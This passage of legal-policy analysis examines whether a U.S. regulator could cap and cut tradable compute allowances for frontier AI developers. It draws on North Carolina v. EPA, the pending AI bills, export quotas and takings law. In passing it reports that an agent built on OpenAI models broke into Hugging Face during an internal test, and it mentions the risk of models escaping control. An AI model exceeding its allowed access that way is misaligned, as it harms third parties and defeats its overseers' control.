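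Power stations that met those budgets would have had many spare allowances from the 1990 scheme. EPA dealt with the excess by requiring power stations in states that joined the trading programme to surrender two allowances for each ton from 2010, and more from 2015. The court's opinion gives the 2015 ratio as 2.68, although a 65 per cent cut works out at 2.86. An operator with 10,000 allowances could therefore have emitted 5,000 tons in 2010 and, at the 2.86 ratio, about 3,500 in 2015. States that stayed out of the trading programme had to retire the excess in other ways.

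Several power companies sued, and in *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected each of EPA's justifications. The two sides disagreed about whether EPA counted as "the United States", but they agreed that the clause gave EPA no power of its own. The clause only stops other laws from restricting a power that exists elsewhere, so the judges never decided who "the United States" was. Congress can change its own scheme, but in 2008 it had not done so.

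EPA argued that its authority over pollution crossing state lines let it set up a new market that accepted the old allowances, which were issued under Title IV, the acid rain law, and cancel them in the old market once companies had used them in the new one. The judges found nothing in the provision about removing allowances from the old market. Environmental groups supporting EPA pointed to its general power to make regulations necessary for its functions, but the court said that retiring the allowances wasn't necessary for this function. EPA also argued that it was only logical to fit the two schemes together. The court accepted that EPA could reasonably consider the effect on the old market, but said that "no statute confers authority on EPA to terminate or limit Title IV allowances".

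The clause did not change EPA's legal power. If a compute statute had the same clause and otherwise directed the regulator only to issue allowances and run the market, Ash would have a strong case.

### Power to cap, power to trade

The power companies also won on the size of the cut. EPA had started from the allowances that Congress handed out in 1990 to deal with acid rain, which were based on data from the mid-1980s. The court saw no connection between those numbers and fine particles in 2015. EPA defended its cuts of 50 and 65 per cent as cost-effective and equitable, and it wanted to preserve a successful market, but Congress had listed neither fairness nor the health of the market among the aims of the provision EPA was using. A compute regulator told to reduce the risk of losing control of AI would likewise have to explain why 105 units serves that purpose better than 120. The efficiency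 formula helps because it ties each cut to a measurement.

The court applied the same reasoning to nitrogen oxides, which the rule also covered. EPA had given states with many coal plants extra allowances because cutting emissions from those plants would be harder. Louisiana, which burned more gas and oil, got 29,593 tons instead of 42,319. EPA admitted that its only reason was fairness, and the court held that the law gave it no authority to make one state share another's burden. A compute regulator that wanted to give Cedar extra allowances because it is small, or to lower a careful developer's surrender ratio as Christoph proposes, would need Congress to let it act for those reasons.

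North Carolina challenged EPA's trading programmes as too lenient and won. The law required each state to eliminate its own significant contribution to pollution in other states, but regional trading let a power station buy allowances from another state and keep polluting. So a regulator with the power to limit an activity may not have the power to let companies trade allowances for it.

The court threw out the whole rule, including parts that had survived challenge, because EPA had adopted it as one integral action. If a regulator issues the cap, the allocation and the trading rules together, a court could strike down the cap because of an error in the trading rules.

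### What happened to the allowances

The companies that sued to protect the value of their allowances won the case, but the allowances then lost most of their remaining value. The price had passed $1,500 a ton in late 2005, after EPA issued the rule, partly because buyers expected allowances to become scarcer. It had already fallen a long way when the court ruled in July 2008, and the ruling cut it by more than half, because without the surrender ratio there were too many allowances.

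In December 2008 the same court reversed its decision to throw out the rule. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), explains that throwing it out would have sacrificed, at least temporarily, the cleaner air it protected. The court left the rule in force until EPA could replace it, but did not withdraw its finding that the rule was unlawful. Power stations in the trading programme therefore gave up two allowances per ton from 2010 to 2014 under a ratio that EPA had no power to impose.

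EPA's replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011, ended what was left of the old market by creating new allowances and not accepting the old ones. At EPA's 2012 auction, an allowance from the 1990 scheme sold for less than a dollar. Each still permitted one ton under the acid rain law, as the court had insisted, but the new rule was now the tighter limit almost everywhere that mattered. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their spare allowances now held allowances worth almost nothing.

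The ruling slowed the tightening without preventing it, and it badly damaged trust in the market. Hunton's *Fixing CAIR*, a law firm's note on the rule, said the decision had put other cap-and-trade schemes under the Clean Air Act in doubt. EPA eventually got its cuts because it had a separate power to regulate the same pollution. A compute regulator might have no second statute to fall back on. Even if it did, using it could take years. EPA took six, and if algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, it would improve about 250-fold in that time.

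### How courts read an agency's powers now

EPA lost in 2008 even though courts then followed *Chevron* (1984), which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may not defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

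After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set whatever limit it finds "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. If Congress told a regulator to set the number of compute allowances each year at the level it judged necessary to prevent a stated danger, a court would probably let the regulator choose between 105 and 120. If the statute instead told the regulator to "administer" the allowances, judges would decide whether that includes cutting them, and they might well rule that it does not.

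Courts also expect clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used this "major questions" doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, noting that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon. Rationing the compute of the richest companies in the world would surely count as a major question. Defenders of the regulator could answer that Congress often uses broad language because it can't foresee the danger, as is the case with AI. The present Supreme Court hasn't found that argument persuasive, so anyone who wants an agency to run a cap should assume that the statute must expressly authorize the cap, the cuts and the trading.

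### The procedure for a cut

A regulator with the power to cut allowances must still follow the right procedure, which depends on whether it is changing the rules for everyone or punishing one company. Most U.S. federal agencies follow the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

Lowering the cap for all developers requires a rule, so the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and issue a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Each step can be short, but agencies that expect a lawsuit spend months or years building the record. A court can set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence. The court can also suspend the rule while it decides, and effective compute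 would keep growing in the meantime even if the regulator eventually won.

An agency can skip public comment if it has good cause, such as an emergency. The sudden discovery that a model was escaping its developer's control would probably qualify. The 60 per cent cut required every year would not, because it is predictable. The regulator would do better to put the efficiency formula through the full procedure once. Developers could then dispute each year's measurements but not reopen the whole policy.

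Taking away one company's licence requires different steps. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, the agency must first tell the company in writing what it did wrong and give it a chance to show that it complies or to fix the problem. The agency can skip this if the company acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Suppose Birch's reports to the auditors leave out a training run. If Birch hid the run deliberately, the regulator can immediately start proceedings to revoke its licence. If a contractor mislabelled the jobs by mistake, Birch gets a chance to correct them, unless the regulator can show that waiting would be dangerous.

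The same statute defines a licence broadly enough to include almost any form of official permission, so it may well cover allowances too. A regulator that confiscated Birch's allowances as a penalty would probably have to give the company notice. But a 30 per cent cut to everyone's allowances would not be based on any one company's conduct, so a court would probably treat it as rulemaking.

A regulator can't avoid this by issuing short licences. If a company applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, section 558(c) keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides, so a regulator that wanted Cedar's annual licence to lapse would still have to rule on Cedar's application. Allowances that each cover a single year's compute are easier to let expire, because a new year's allowances are arguably a new permission. Cedar's lawyers would argue that the activity is continuous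 and each new allowance only renews the last, so the statute should specify which view applies.

### What the pending bills would allow

By early December 2026, three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, and a separate bill would let the government shut systems down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The paper describes no trading scheme in any of the three.

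| Proposal | Main power | Could it support a compute allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Require companies to keep within limits on capability growth or development inputs | It could support limits on each company's compute, but it has no evident basis for trading |
| MONITOR Act | Approve a model before release | It could support a licence, but a cap on compute would need more |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | No |
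| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, about testing.) Under the draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is plainly an input to developing a model, so CAISI could presumably require Ash to keep within 55 units a year.

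Whether CAISI could lower Ash's limit every year is less clear. If companies specify their own bounds, CAISI may have to accept a number that Ash chose. Ash could also read the phrase as covering the *rate of growth* of inputs, and argue that a growth rate of zero is the strictest limit CAISI may set. If the phrase instead covers the inputs themselves, nothing stops CAISI from lowering the limit. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between these readings without deferring to CAISI. Hashim and colleagues think the wording lets CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which would suggest that CAISI could also lower the limit each year.

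The quoted words don't mention selling. Each bound applies to one company's own development, so if Cedar stayed under its bound, it would have no unused permission to transfer to Ash. CAISI could raise Ash's bound when Cedar needed less, but officials would then be reallocating compute themselves. Turning bounds into tradable permits would invite the objection North Carolina made to EPA, as well as a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

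Another weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt AI systems. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on inputs would probably start in the summer of 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models by requiring developers to get approval before release. This would provide the licensing half of an allowance scheme. But a developer could train a model and use it internally to build the next one without releasing anything. Approval would also come after the developer had used the compute. A regulator might try to refuse any model trained on more than a stated amount of compute, which would limit the compute used for each released model but not the total.

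Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The summer version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, defined a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) shows that this count included later substantial modifications. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes that bill's emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power covers development, which a release licence does not, it could halt a training run. To cut the whole industry's compute by 60 per cent, however, the Secretary would have to find such a risk at every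 company every year.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that defying an emergency order would cost them up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, that companies offer to outsiders and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models, including one OpenAI had not released, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill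 two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not have covered it. If the bill doesn't apply to unreleased models, the department couldn't use it to limit the compute used to train them.

Other proposals would deliberately withhold the power to tighten. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing for models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This may be a reasonable check on officials when a threshold triggers testing, but a cap that has to fall every year would need an annual vote in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

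Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Having a judge apply that test would protect companies from a vindictive government, but it is hard to see how the test could justify a general cut in compute allowances.

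Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters raises the opposite worry, that it might give companies too much protection. According to Broadband Breakfast, the plan, which is not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold ten-year charters, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Better algorithms would soon make a compute limit fixed in a charter meaningless, and a company would argue that its charter protected it from any new limit.

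President Trump can veto whichever bill advances, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. States may act without waiting for Congress, and none of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still try its own compute cap.

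### Export quotas, which change in days

The US government has already set quotas on compute, and it has changed them far faster than any of the bills would allow. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without a national limit, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries each got about 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allocation. The Commerce Department would count licences for large shipments against a country's total and refuse further ones when the total ran out. Data-centre companies that met the department's security conditions would have separate limits.

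Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule two days earlier, so its country allocations never limited anyone.

Commerce's export-control bureau tightened the rules just as quickly with the replacement, which it issued on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November. ChinaTalk puts the rule's licensing threshold at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Officials will judge applications case by case, with no stated factors. The bureau had earlier returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200 chips, which are faster than H100s, without acting on them.

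The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made this speed possible. It gives the president broad power to control exports for national security and foreign policy. The act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public comment, the protections for licensees in section 558 and ordinary judicial review. Ash could not demand notice and a chance to comply, or ask a court whether the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. It could still bring constitutional claims, and perhaps argue that an official had plainly exceeded the statute. Commerce's regulations also let it revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. Exporters know this when they apply, so Commerce did not have to give existing providers 90 days.

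Export quotas also have no owners. A country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule belonged to no company. Removing it disappointed chip buyers, but no company had recorded it as an asset.

The exemption covers exports, so it would not protect a cut to a domestic compute cap. Congress could write a similar exemption into a compute statute. The regulator could then lower the cap within days, but it could raise the cap or favour one developer just as fast, with no duty to explain itself. The Diffusion Rule shows this danger, since a new administration dropped the allocations four months after the old one had published them. Enforcement is also discretionary, and ChinaTalk doubts whether Commerce will enforce the November rule. Much less procedural protection would be lost if the exemption covered only emergency freezes that expired after a few months unless the regulator completed an ordinary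 rulemaking.

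## Whether an allowance is property in American law

Suppose Congress gives the regulator clear power to cut the cap, and the regulator follows every step of the procedure. Ash can no longer ask a court to overturn the cut from 150 allowances to 105, but it can still ask for money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Ash's claim rests on three premises:

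- The allowances were Ash's private property.
- The government took them for public use when it cut the cap.
- The government paid no compensation.

A takings claim over a cut in allowances would depend on whether an allowance is property and whether the cut takes it. The lack of compensation would be undisputed, and courts read "public use" so broadly that a safety measure would easily qualify. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for nearly all large takings claims against the federal government, decides the property question first, so a company with no property interest loses before the court considers how much the cut cost it.

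If Ash won, the cap would still be 105. Courts normally award money for a taking and leave the measure in place, as long as the owner has a way to sue for compensation. The usual award is the market value of what the government took, ignoring any price change that its own action caused. The three developers lose 45 allowances between them, so at the old price of $30 million each the government would owe $1.35 billion. If it had to cut the cap by 60 per cent to offset better algorithms, it would owe $2.7 billion for the first year alone, and Congress might well prefer to leave the cap unchanged.

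### Property against whom?

An allowance can be property in a dispute between two companies but not in a dispute with the government that issued it. Courts faced this issue with peanut quotas, which until 2002 guaranteed the American farmers who held them a high price on a set weight of peanuts. The Federal Circuit's *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association, Inc. v. United States* (2005) lists state decisions in which judges divided quotas in divorces and held that a seller who failed to hand one over had broken the contract. In 1985, however, another federal appeals court held that growers had no protected property interest in their quotas.

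The Constitution protects property but doesn't create it, so courts look to other law to determine what an owner has. Ash owns its chips under ordinary law that existed long before anyone proposed a compute cap. Its allowances exist only because a statute created them, and the limits in that statute are part of what Ash received. Congress can change the statute, but Cedar can't, so Cedar has to respect Ash's allowances as they stand.

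A holder may also have a right to a fair procedure without a right to be paid. In 1998 a federal appeals court treated a fishing quota permit as property under due process because the fisheries agency had to issue one to any applicant who met the requirements. The government later argued that property protected by due process is different from property it must pay for, and the Federal Circuit has distinguished the two. So even if Birch is entitled to notice before it loses allowances as a penalty, it may have no right to be paid for them.

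### What lawmakers have written into the permits

In the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, Congress stated that an allowance "does not constitute a property right". That clause did not help the Environmental Protection Agency in 2008, but it would have made a claim for compensation very difficult. The same section required the agency to reduce the basic allocations pro rata if they would otherwise exceed the national cap, so power companies knew from the start that their allocations might shrink.

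The Magnuson-Stevens Act, which governs fishing in federal waters, allows the government to revoke, limit or modify a quota share at any time and gives the holder no right to compensation. It also gives the holder no interest in a fish before it is caught. The sulphur dioxide clause does not mention compensation, so a court has to infer from the lack of a property right that the government owes nothing.

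California's carbon regulations describe an allowance as a limited authorization to emit that is not property, and reserve the state's power to terminate or limit it. But in 2017 a California appeals court upheld the state's auctions against a claim that they were an illegal tax, partly because bidders were buying something valuable that they could freely sell. A company whose carbon allowances the state cancelled would cite that decision to argue that they were property.

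Courts generally accept these disclaimers. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government condemned part of an Arizona ranch that was worth more because its owners held permits to graze cattle on neighbouring federal land. The statute authorizing the permits provided that they created no right or interest in that land, and the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the value the permits added.

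A legislature's power to decide what counts as property has a limit, which matters more for chips than for allowances. In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith* (1980), a Florida court clerk kept the interest on private money deposited with the court, under a state law that made the interest public. The Supreme Court held that a state can't turn private property into public property just by declaring it so. Congress can define an allowance however it likes because it created the allowance, but it can't simply declare that Ash's data centre was never Ash's property.

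### Two fishing permits

Paul Conti fished for swordfish in the Atlantic with drift gillnets, which also entangle whales and sea turtles. In 1999 the National Marine Fisheries Service banned the nets from his fishery, and he sued for the value of his permit, boat and gear. He lost in *Conti v. U.S.* (2002), where the Federal Circuit held that the permit was a revocable licence because he couldn't sell it or keep other people out of the fishery, and the government could revoke, suspend or change it.

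American Pelagic, a fishing company, had a more sympathetic case. A 1993 study for the Senate Finance Committee had concluded that only larger ships could make the American mackerel industry more competitive. In 1997 the government would have allowed a catch of 1.18 million tonnes, but fishermen landed about 15,400. The company invested nearly $40 million in the *Atlantic Star*, a 369-foot trawler that could freeze its catch on board, and the fisheries service gave it the necessary permits. Congress then cancelled the permits through a spending-bill rider that affected no other ship at the time.

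The Federal Circuit held in *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004) that the company's fishing permits weren't property either. The company couldn't sell them, and they gave it no exclusive right to fish. It argued that the fisheries service could refuse or revoke a permit only for specific reasons, such as an offence, but the regulations also let the service deny one for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

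A developer's licence to train frontier models resembles these permits, since the regulator could license a new company without breaking any promise to Ash. Allowances are harder to classify because Ash can sell them and, as long as the cap holds, nobody can dilute them by issuing more.

### The peanut quotas

The peanut case is the closest match. Under a 1996 law, the government supported quota peanuts at $610 a ton, while the rate for other peanuts in 1997 was $132. Holders could sell or lease their quotas to other farms in the same state. In 2002 Congress replaced the quotas with a programme that supported only people who shared the risk of growing peanuts. Four owners who had leased out their quotas got nothing from the new programme and sued.

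The Federal Circuit held that the quotas were property. Holders could transfer them, and the limits on who could buy them didn't stop them from being property, because the law also restricts sales of alcohol and firearms. The quotas were also exclusive, because each gave a farmer a fixed price for a fixed weight however many quotas the government gave to others. A fishing licence, by contrast, loses a little value whenever the government issues another. By this reasoning, a tradable compute allowance under a firm cap would probably be property unless the statute provided otherwise.

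But the owners lost, because the court held that the quota was entirely the product of a government programme and that nothing in the statute prevented Congress from changing or ending it. The judges compared quotas to food stamps, the vouchers that the US government gave poor households to buy food. Someone who steals food stamps has stolen property, but the government can end the programme without compensating people who expected to receive more. Congress had offered quota holders some money when it ended the quotas, but the court found no taking and so never considered whether the amount was fair.

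The owners also pointed out that the 1996 law set the support for every crop up to 2002 and that Congress changed it a year early. The judges took the end date as a sign that Congress meant the support to be temporary, not as a promise to keep it until then. A compute statute that listed the caps up to 2035 would probably not bind Congress to them either. The court left an exception, however, for benefits that the statute or surrounding circumstances show to be irrevocable.

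The food stamp comparison helps a regulator most when it cuts a future year's allowances. It applies less clearly to allowances already in a company's account, because the court's example was a programme that ended before the government issued the stamps. If the regulator cancelled allowances that Ash had bought and banked, Ash could argue that they were like stamps it had already received. Allowances that expire every December would rarely raise this problem.

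### Shares that holders can sell

A fishing company called Fishermen's Finest later brought a claim that tried to combine the best parts of the earlier cases. It held licences and quota shares for fishing off Alaska, which it could transfer with official approval. It commissioned a new ship, then learned that the shipyard had used foreign steel, which made the ship ineligible to fish in American waters. Congress waived the rule for that ship but limited how much the company's vessels could catch until 2024. The company claimed that the limits took its quota shares.

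In *Fishermen's Finest, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit ruled against a company that claimed its fishing quota shares were property. The company conceded that the shares weren't property if the government could freely revoke them, and the court held that the Magnuson-Stevens Act allowed this. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether being able to sell a quota makes it property. The Act allows revocation "in accordance with this chapter", which the company took to mean only in the situations the chapter lists. The court read the phrase to allow any revocation that doesn't conflict with the Act. It also rejected an argument that the tax authorities treat permits as property, because the government taxes privileges as well as property.

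| What the holder had | Could the holder sell it? | Was it exclusive? | Had the government kept the power to end it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swordfishing permit (2002) | No | No | Yes | Not property |
| Mackerel and herring permits (2004) | No | No | Yes | Not property |
| Peanut quota (2005) | Yes, within the state | Yes | The statute didn't say it couldn't | Property, but no compensation |
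| Alaskan licences and quota shares (2023) | Yes, with approval | Court did not decide | Yes, in the statute | Not property |
| Compute allowance under a firm cap | Yes | Probably | Depends on the statute | Undecided |

The holders lost all four cases, and the government's reserved power to revoke mattered more than whether the holders could sell. If a statute created compute allowances and reserved the power to cut them, a claim would probably fail at the first step, which is showing that the allowances are property. If the statute did not reserve that power, Ash could probably show that it had property, but would then face the peanut ruling.

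The law on radio licences, which are also scarce and tradable, could still change this. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission authorised Ligado, a satellite company, to offer wireless services on certain frequencies. Ligado claims that Defense Department operations prevent it from using them. The trial court held that the licence counted as property for a takings claim. In March 2026 the appeals court found that it didn't have enough information to decide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Circuit Sends Spectrum Property Rights Case Back for More Briefing* (2026). The two sides hadn't adequately argued whether a federal statute had created a private property right, according to Inverse Condemnation, a blog about takings law. The commission sells many of its licences at auction, sometimes for billions of dollars, so a ruling for Ligado would encourage anyone who had bought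 compute allowances from the state.

### A 30 per cent cut to allowances bought at auction

If Ash's allowances count as property and the statute doesn't clearly reserve a power to cut them, the court would then have to decide whether the cut went far enough to be a taking. It would use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court found no taking when the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it. The test considers the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, remarks that the meaning of "character" is often mysterious.

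Suppose the regulator auctions all 150 of next year's allowances at $30 million each, and Ash buys 70 for $2.1 billion. Before the year begins, the regulator cancels 30 per cent of every holding without a refund, leaving Ash with 49. The price rises to $45 million, so the 49 are worth about $2.2 billion, more than Ash paid for 70. Ash is still about $830 million worse off than it would have been without the cut, because it can run only 55 units instead of 70 and has to buy six of the 55 allowances at the higher price. That loss is about a third of the $2.45 billion Ash expected to gain that year.

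Measured by market value, Ash has lost nothing, and even a loss of a third is small by the standards of these cases. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court found no taking when a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential district cut the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000.

Ash would want the court to consider only the 21 cancelled allowances, because those lost all their value. The owner of Grand Central similarly argued that the air above the station was separate property, which the city had entirely taken. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and considered the site as a whole. A court would probably consider all of Ash's allowances together.

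Expectations are the most promising factor for Ash. The peanut owners lost partly because their quota was a benefit that the government gave and could withdraw, whereas Ash paid $2.1 billion. If the auction notice offered 150 allowances and mentioned no possible cut, Ash could reasonably say that it had bought a fixed amount of compute for a year. A claim for breach of contract might be stronger. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld such claims by savings banks. The banks had taken over failing rivals in return for favourable accounting rules, which Congress later abolished.

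The regulator would reply that the price already reflects the risk of a cut. Bidders pay less for an allowance that might shrink, so compensating Ash would pay it twice for the same risk. This argument is persuasive if the auction terms describe the risk, but weak if bidders had no reason to expect it.

The character of the action also depends on how the regulator makes the cut. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme to support raisin prices that required growers to hand over 47 per cent of their crop in one year and 30 per cent in the next. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. A company that lost 30 per cent of its allowances to deletion would probably compare itself to the growers. But allowances, unlike raisins, exist only because of a government programme. The Court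 also accepted that a limit on production might cost growers just as much without being the same kind of taking. By that logic, raising the surrender ratio would be legally safer than deleting allowances, although it would cost Ash just as much.

A court might be more suspicious if the regulator cut only one company's allowances. In the trawler case, the trial judge counted Congress's targeting of a single ship against the government. The appeals court did not address this because it found no property to take. When Fishermen's Finest complained of being singled out, the Federal Circuit replied that this might affect whether the government had taken property, but not whether the company had any.

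Ash would probably lose if the statute reserved the power to cut allowances and the auction notice mentioned that power. It would have a serious case if the regulator sold a fixed quantity without that warning and then cancelled part of it.

### The idle chips

Ash also owns the data centre. If its allowances fall from 70 to 55, about a fifth of its chips will sit idle, and Ash could claim that the government has taken the use of part of the data centre. A disclaimer in the statute that allowances aren't property wouldn't answer this claim, because Ash's ownership of the data centre doesn't come from the statute.

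The owner of the *Atlantic Star* made the same argument about its ship, and the trial judge awarded it $37.3 million for 20 months of lost use. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that owning the ship did not come with a right to fish. Congress had claimed control over fish within 200 miles of the coast before the company bought the hull, so the company never owned a right to catch them. The trial judge in Conti's case found the claim over his boat and nets easier to decide, because Conti could sell them or use them elsewhere.

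Ash is in a better position than either of them. No government has claimed to own computation, and when developers bought their current chips, no law limited how much they could compute. An owner who bought chips before Congress capped compute could plausibly claim that the right to run them came with the purchase. For chips bought after the statute, the cap would be part of the existing law, as the fisheries law was for the trawler. A claim for idle hardware would therefore be strongest just after the scheme began and would weaken as developers replaced their chips.

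One of the government's several answers would be that a chip is personal property, meaning property other than land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking, whatever the government's reasons (the "total wipeout" rule). But the Court also remarked that owners of personal property used in business should know that a new regulation might make it worthless. Lower courts disagree about whether the rule covers anything other than land. Musser describes a tobacco case in which one judge applied it to trade secrets and another thought it should apply only to land.

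Even if the rule covered chips, a cap would rarely make them worthless. If the cap applies only to capabilities work, Ash can use its spare chips to serve customers. If it applies to all computing, Ash could sell or rent them to a company with spare allowances, although every other developer would be trying to do the same. After three annual cuts of 60 per cent, the cap would allow only about 6 per cent of the original compute, and most chips in the country would be close to worthless. But in *Lucas* the Court accepted that an owner who loses 95 per cent of a property's value may get nothing under the rule.

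*Horne* doesn't help Ash much either. It protects personal property that the government takes, but a cap leaves the chips in Ash's building. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this wasn't a taking because the government had never taken possession of the mines. If the government instead ordered Ash to hand over or destroy its chips, it would probably have to pay unless it could rely on an emergency.

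The government would also argue that nobody has a right to use property dangerously. In the 1970s private companies built a plant in South Carolina to reprocess spent nuclear fuel, with official encouragement. President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in 1977 because it could spread material for bombs, and the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim in 1988. The trial judge in the trawler case distinguished fishing from this precedent because fishing isn't inherently dangerous. Training a frontier model might be inherently dangerous, and that danger would be the whole justification for the cap. But the same chips can also do harmless work such as answering emails, so the argument is much stronger for a cap on capabilities work than for one on all computing.

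If the wipeout rule didn't apply, the court would apply the *Penn Central* factors. The Supreme Court noted there that the station's owner could transfer its unused building rights to other sites nearby, which softened its loss. Free, tradable allowances could help the government in the same way, because a developer with idle chips would also hold an asset that had risen in price. Developers that had to buy all their allowances at auction would have nothing to offset their loss.

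Temporary freezes seem unlikely to be takings, but chips are a harder case. In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States*, the Federal Circuit reversed a trial court's finding that the Agriculture Department had taken a large producer's property by restricting the sale of some of its eggs for about two years because of salmonella. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, reasoning that land regains its value when a ban ends. Chips become obsolete within several years, so a year's freeze would destroy a large part of their useful life. A court might give that loss weight as part of the economic impact, though probably not enough to outweigh a real danger.

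### What the state promised

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the best authority for a developer that relied on a promise. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data. Between 1972 and 1978, the government promised by statute to keep data secret if the company marked them as trade secrets. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could use one company's data when it considered a rival's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the agency's uncompensated use of data submitted under the promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no promise, or after the 1978 change, when it knew the new terms.

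The dates would matter in the same way for compute. Suppose the first statute guaranteed each developer 50 allowances a year until 2035, and a later amendment let the regulator cut them. Developers could claim that the amendment broke a promise about the original allowances, but not about any they accepted after it passed. Lawmakers would therefore find it much easier to reserve this power in the first statute than to add it later.

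The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Monsanto's secrets were its property under state law before it gave them to the agency, whereas an allowance exists only under the statute. A developer would also have to show that Congress had actually made a promise, and after the peanut case, a schedule of future caps would probably not be enough.

### Making a licence conditional on a waiver

The government might try to avoid the hardware claim by requiring every developer to give it up in return for a licence. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits such bargains. The state can't use a benefit to make people surrender a constitutional right, even if it is free to refuse that benefit.

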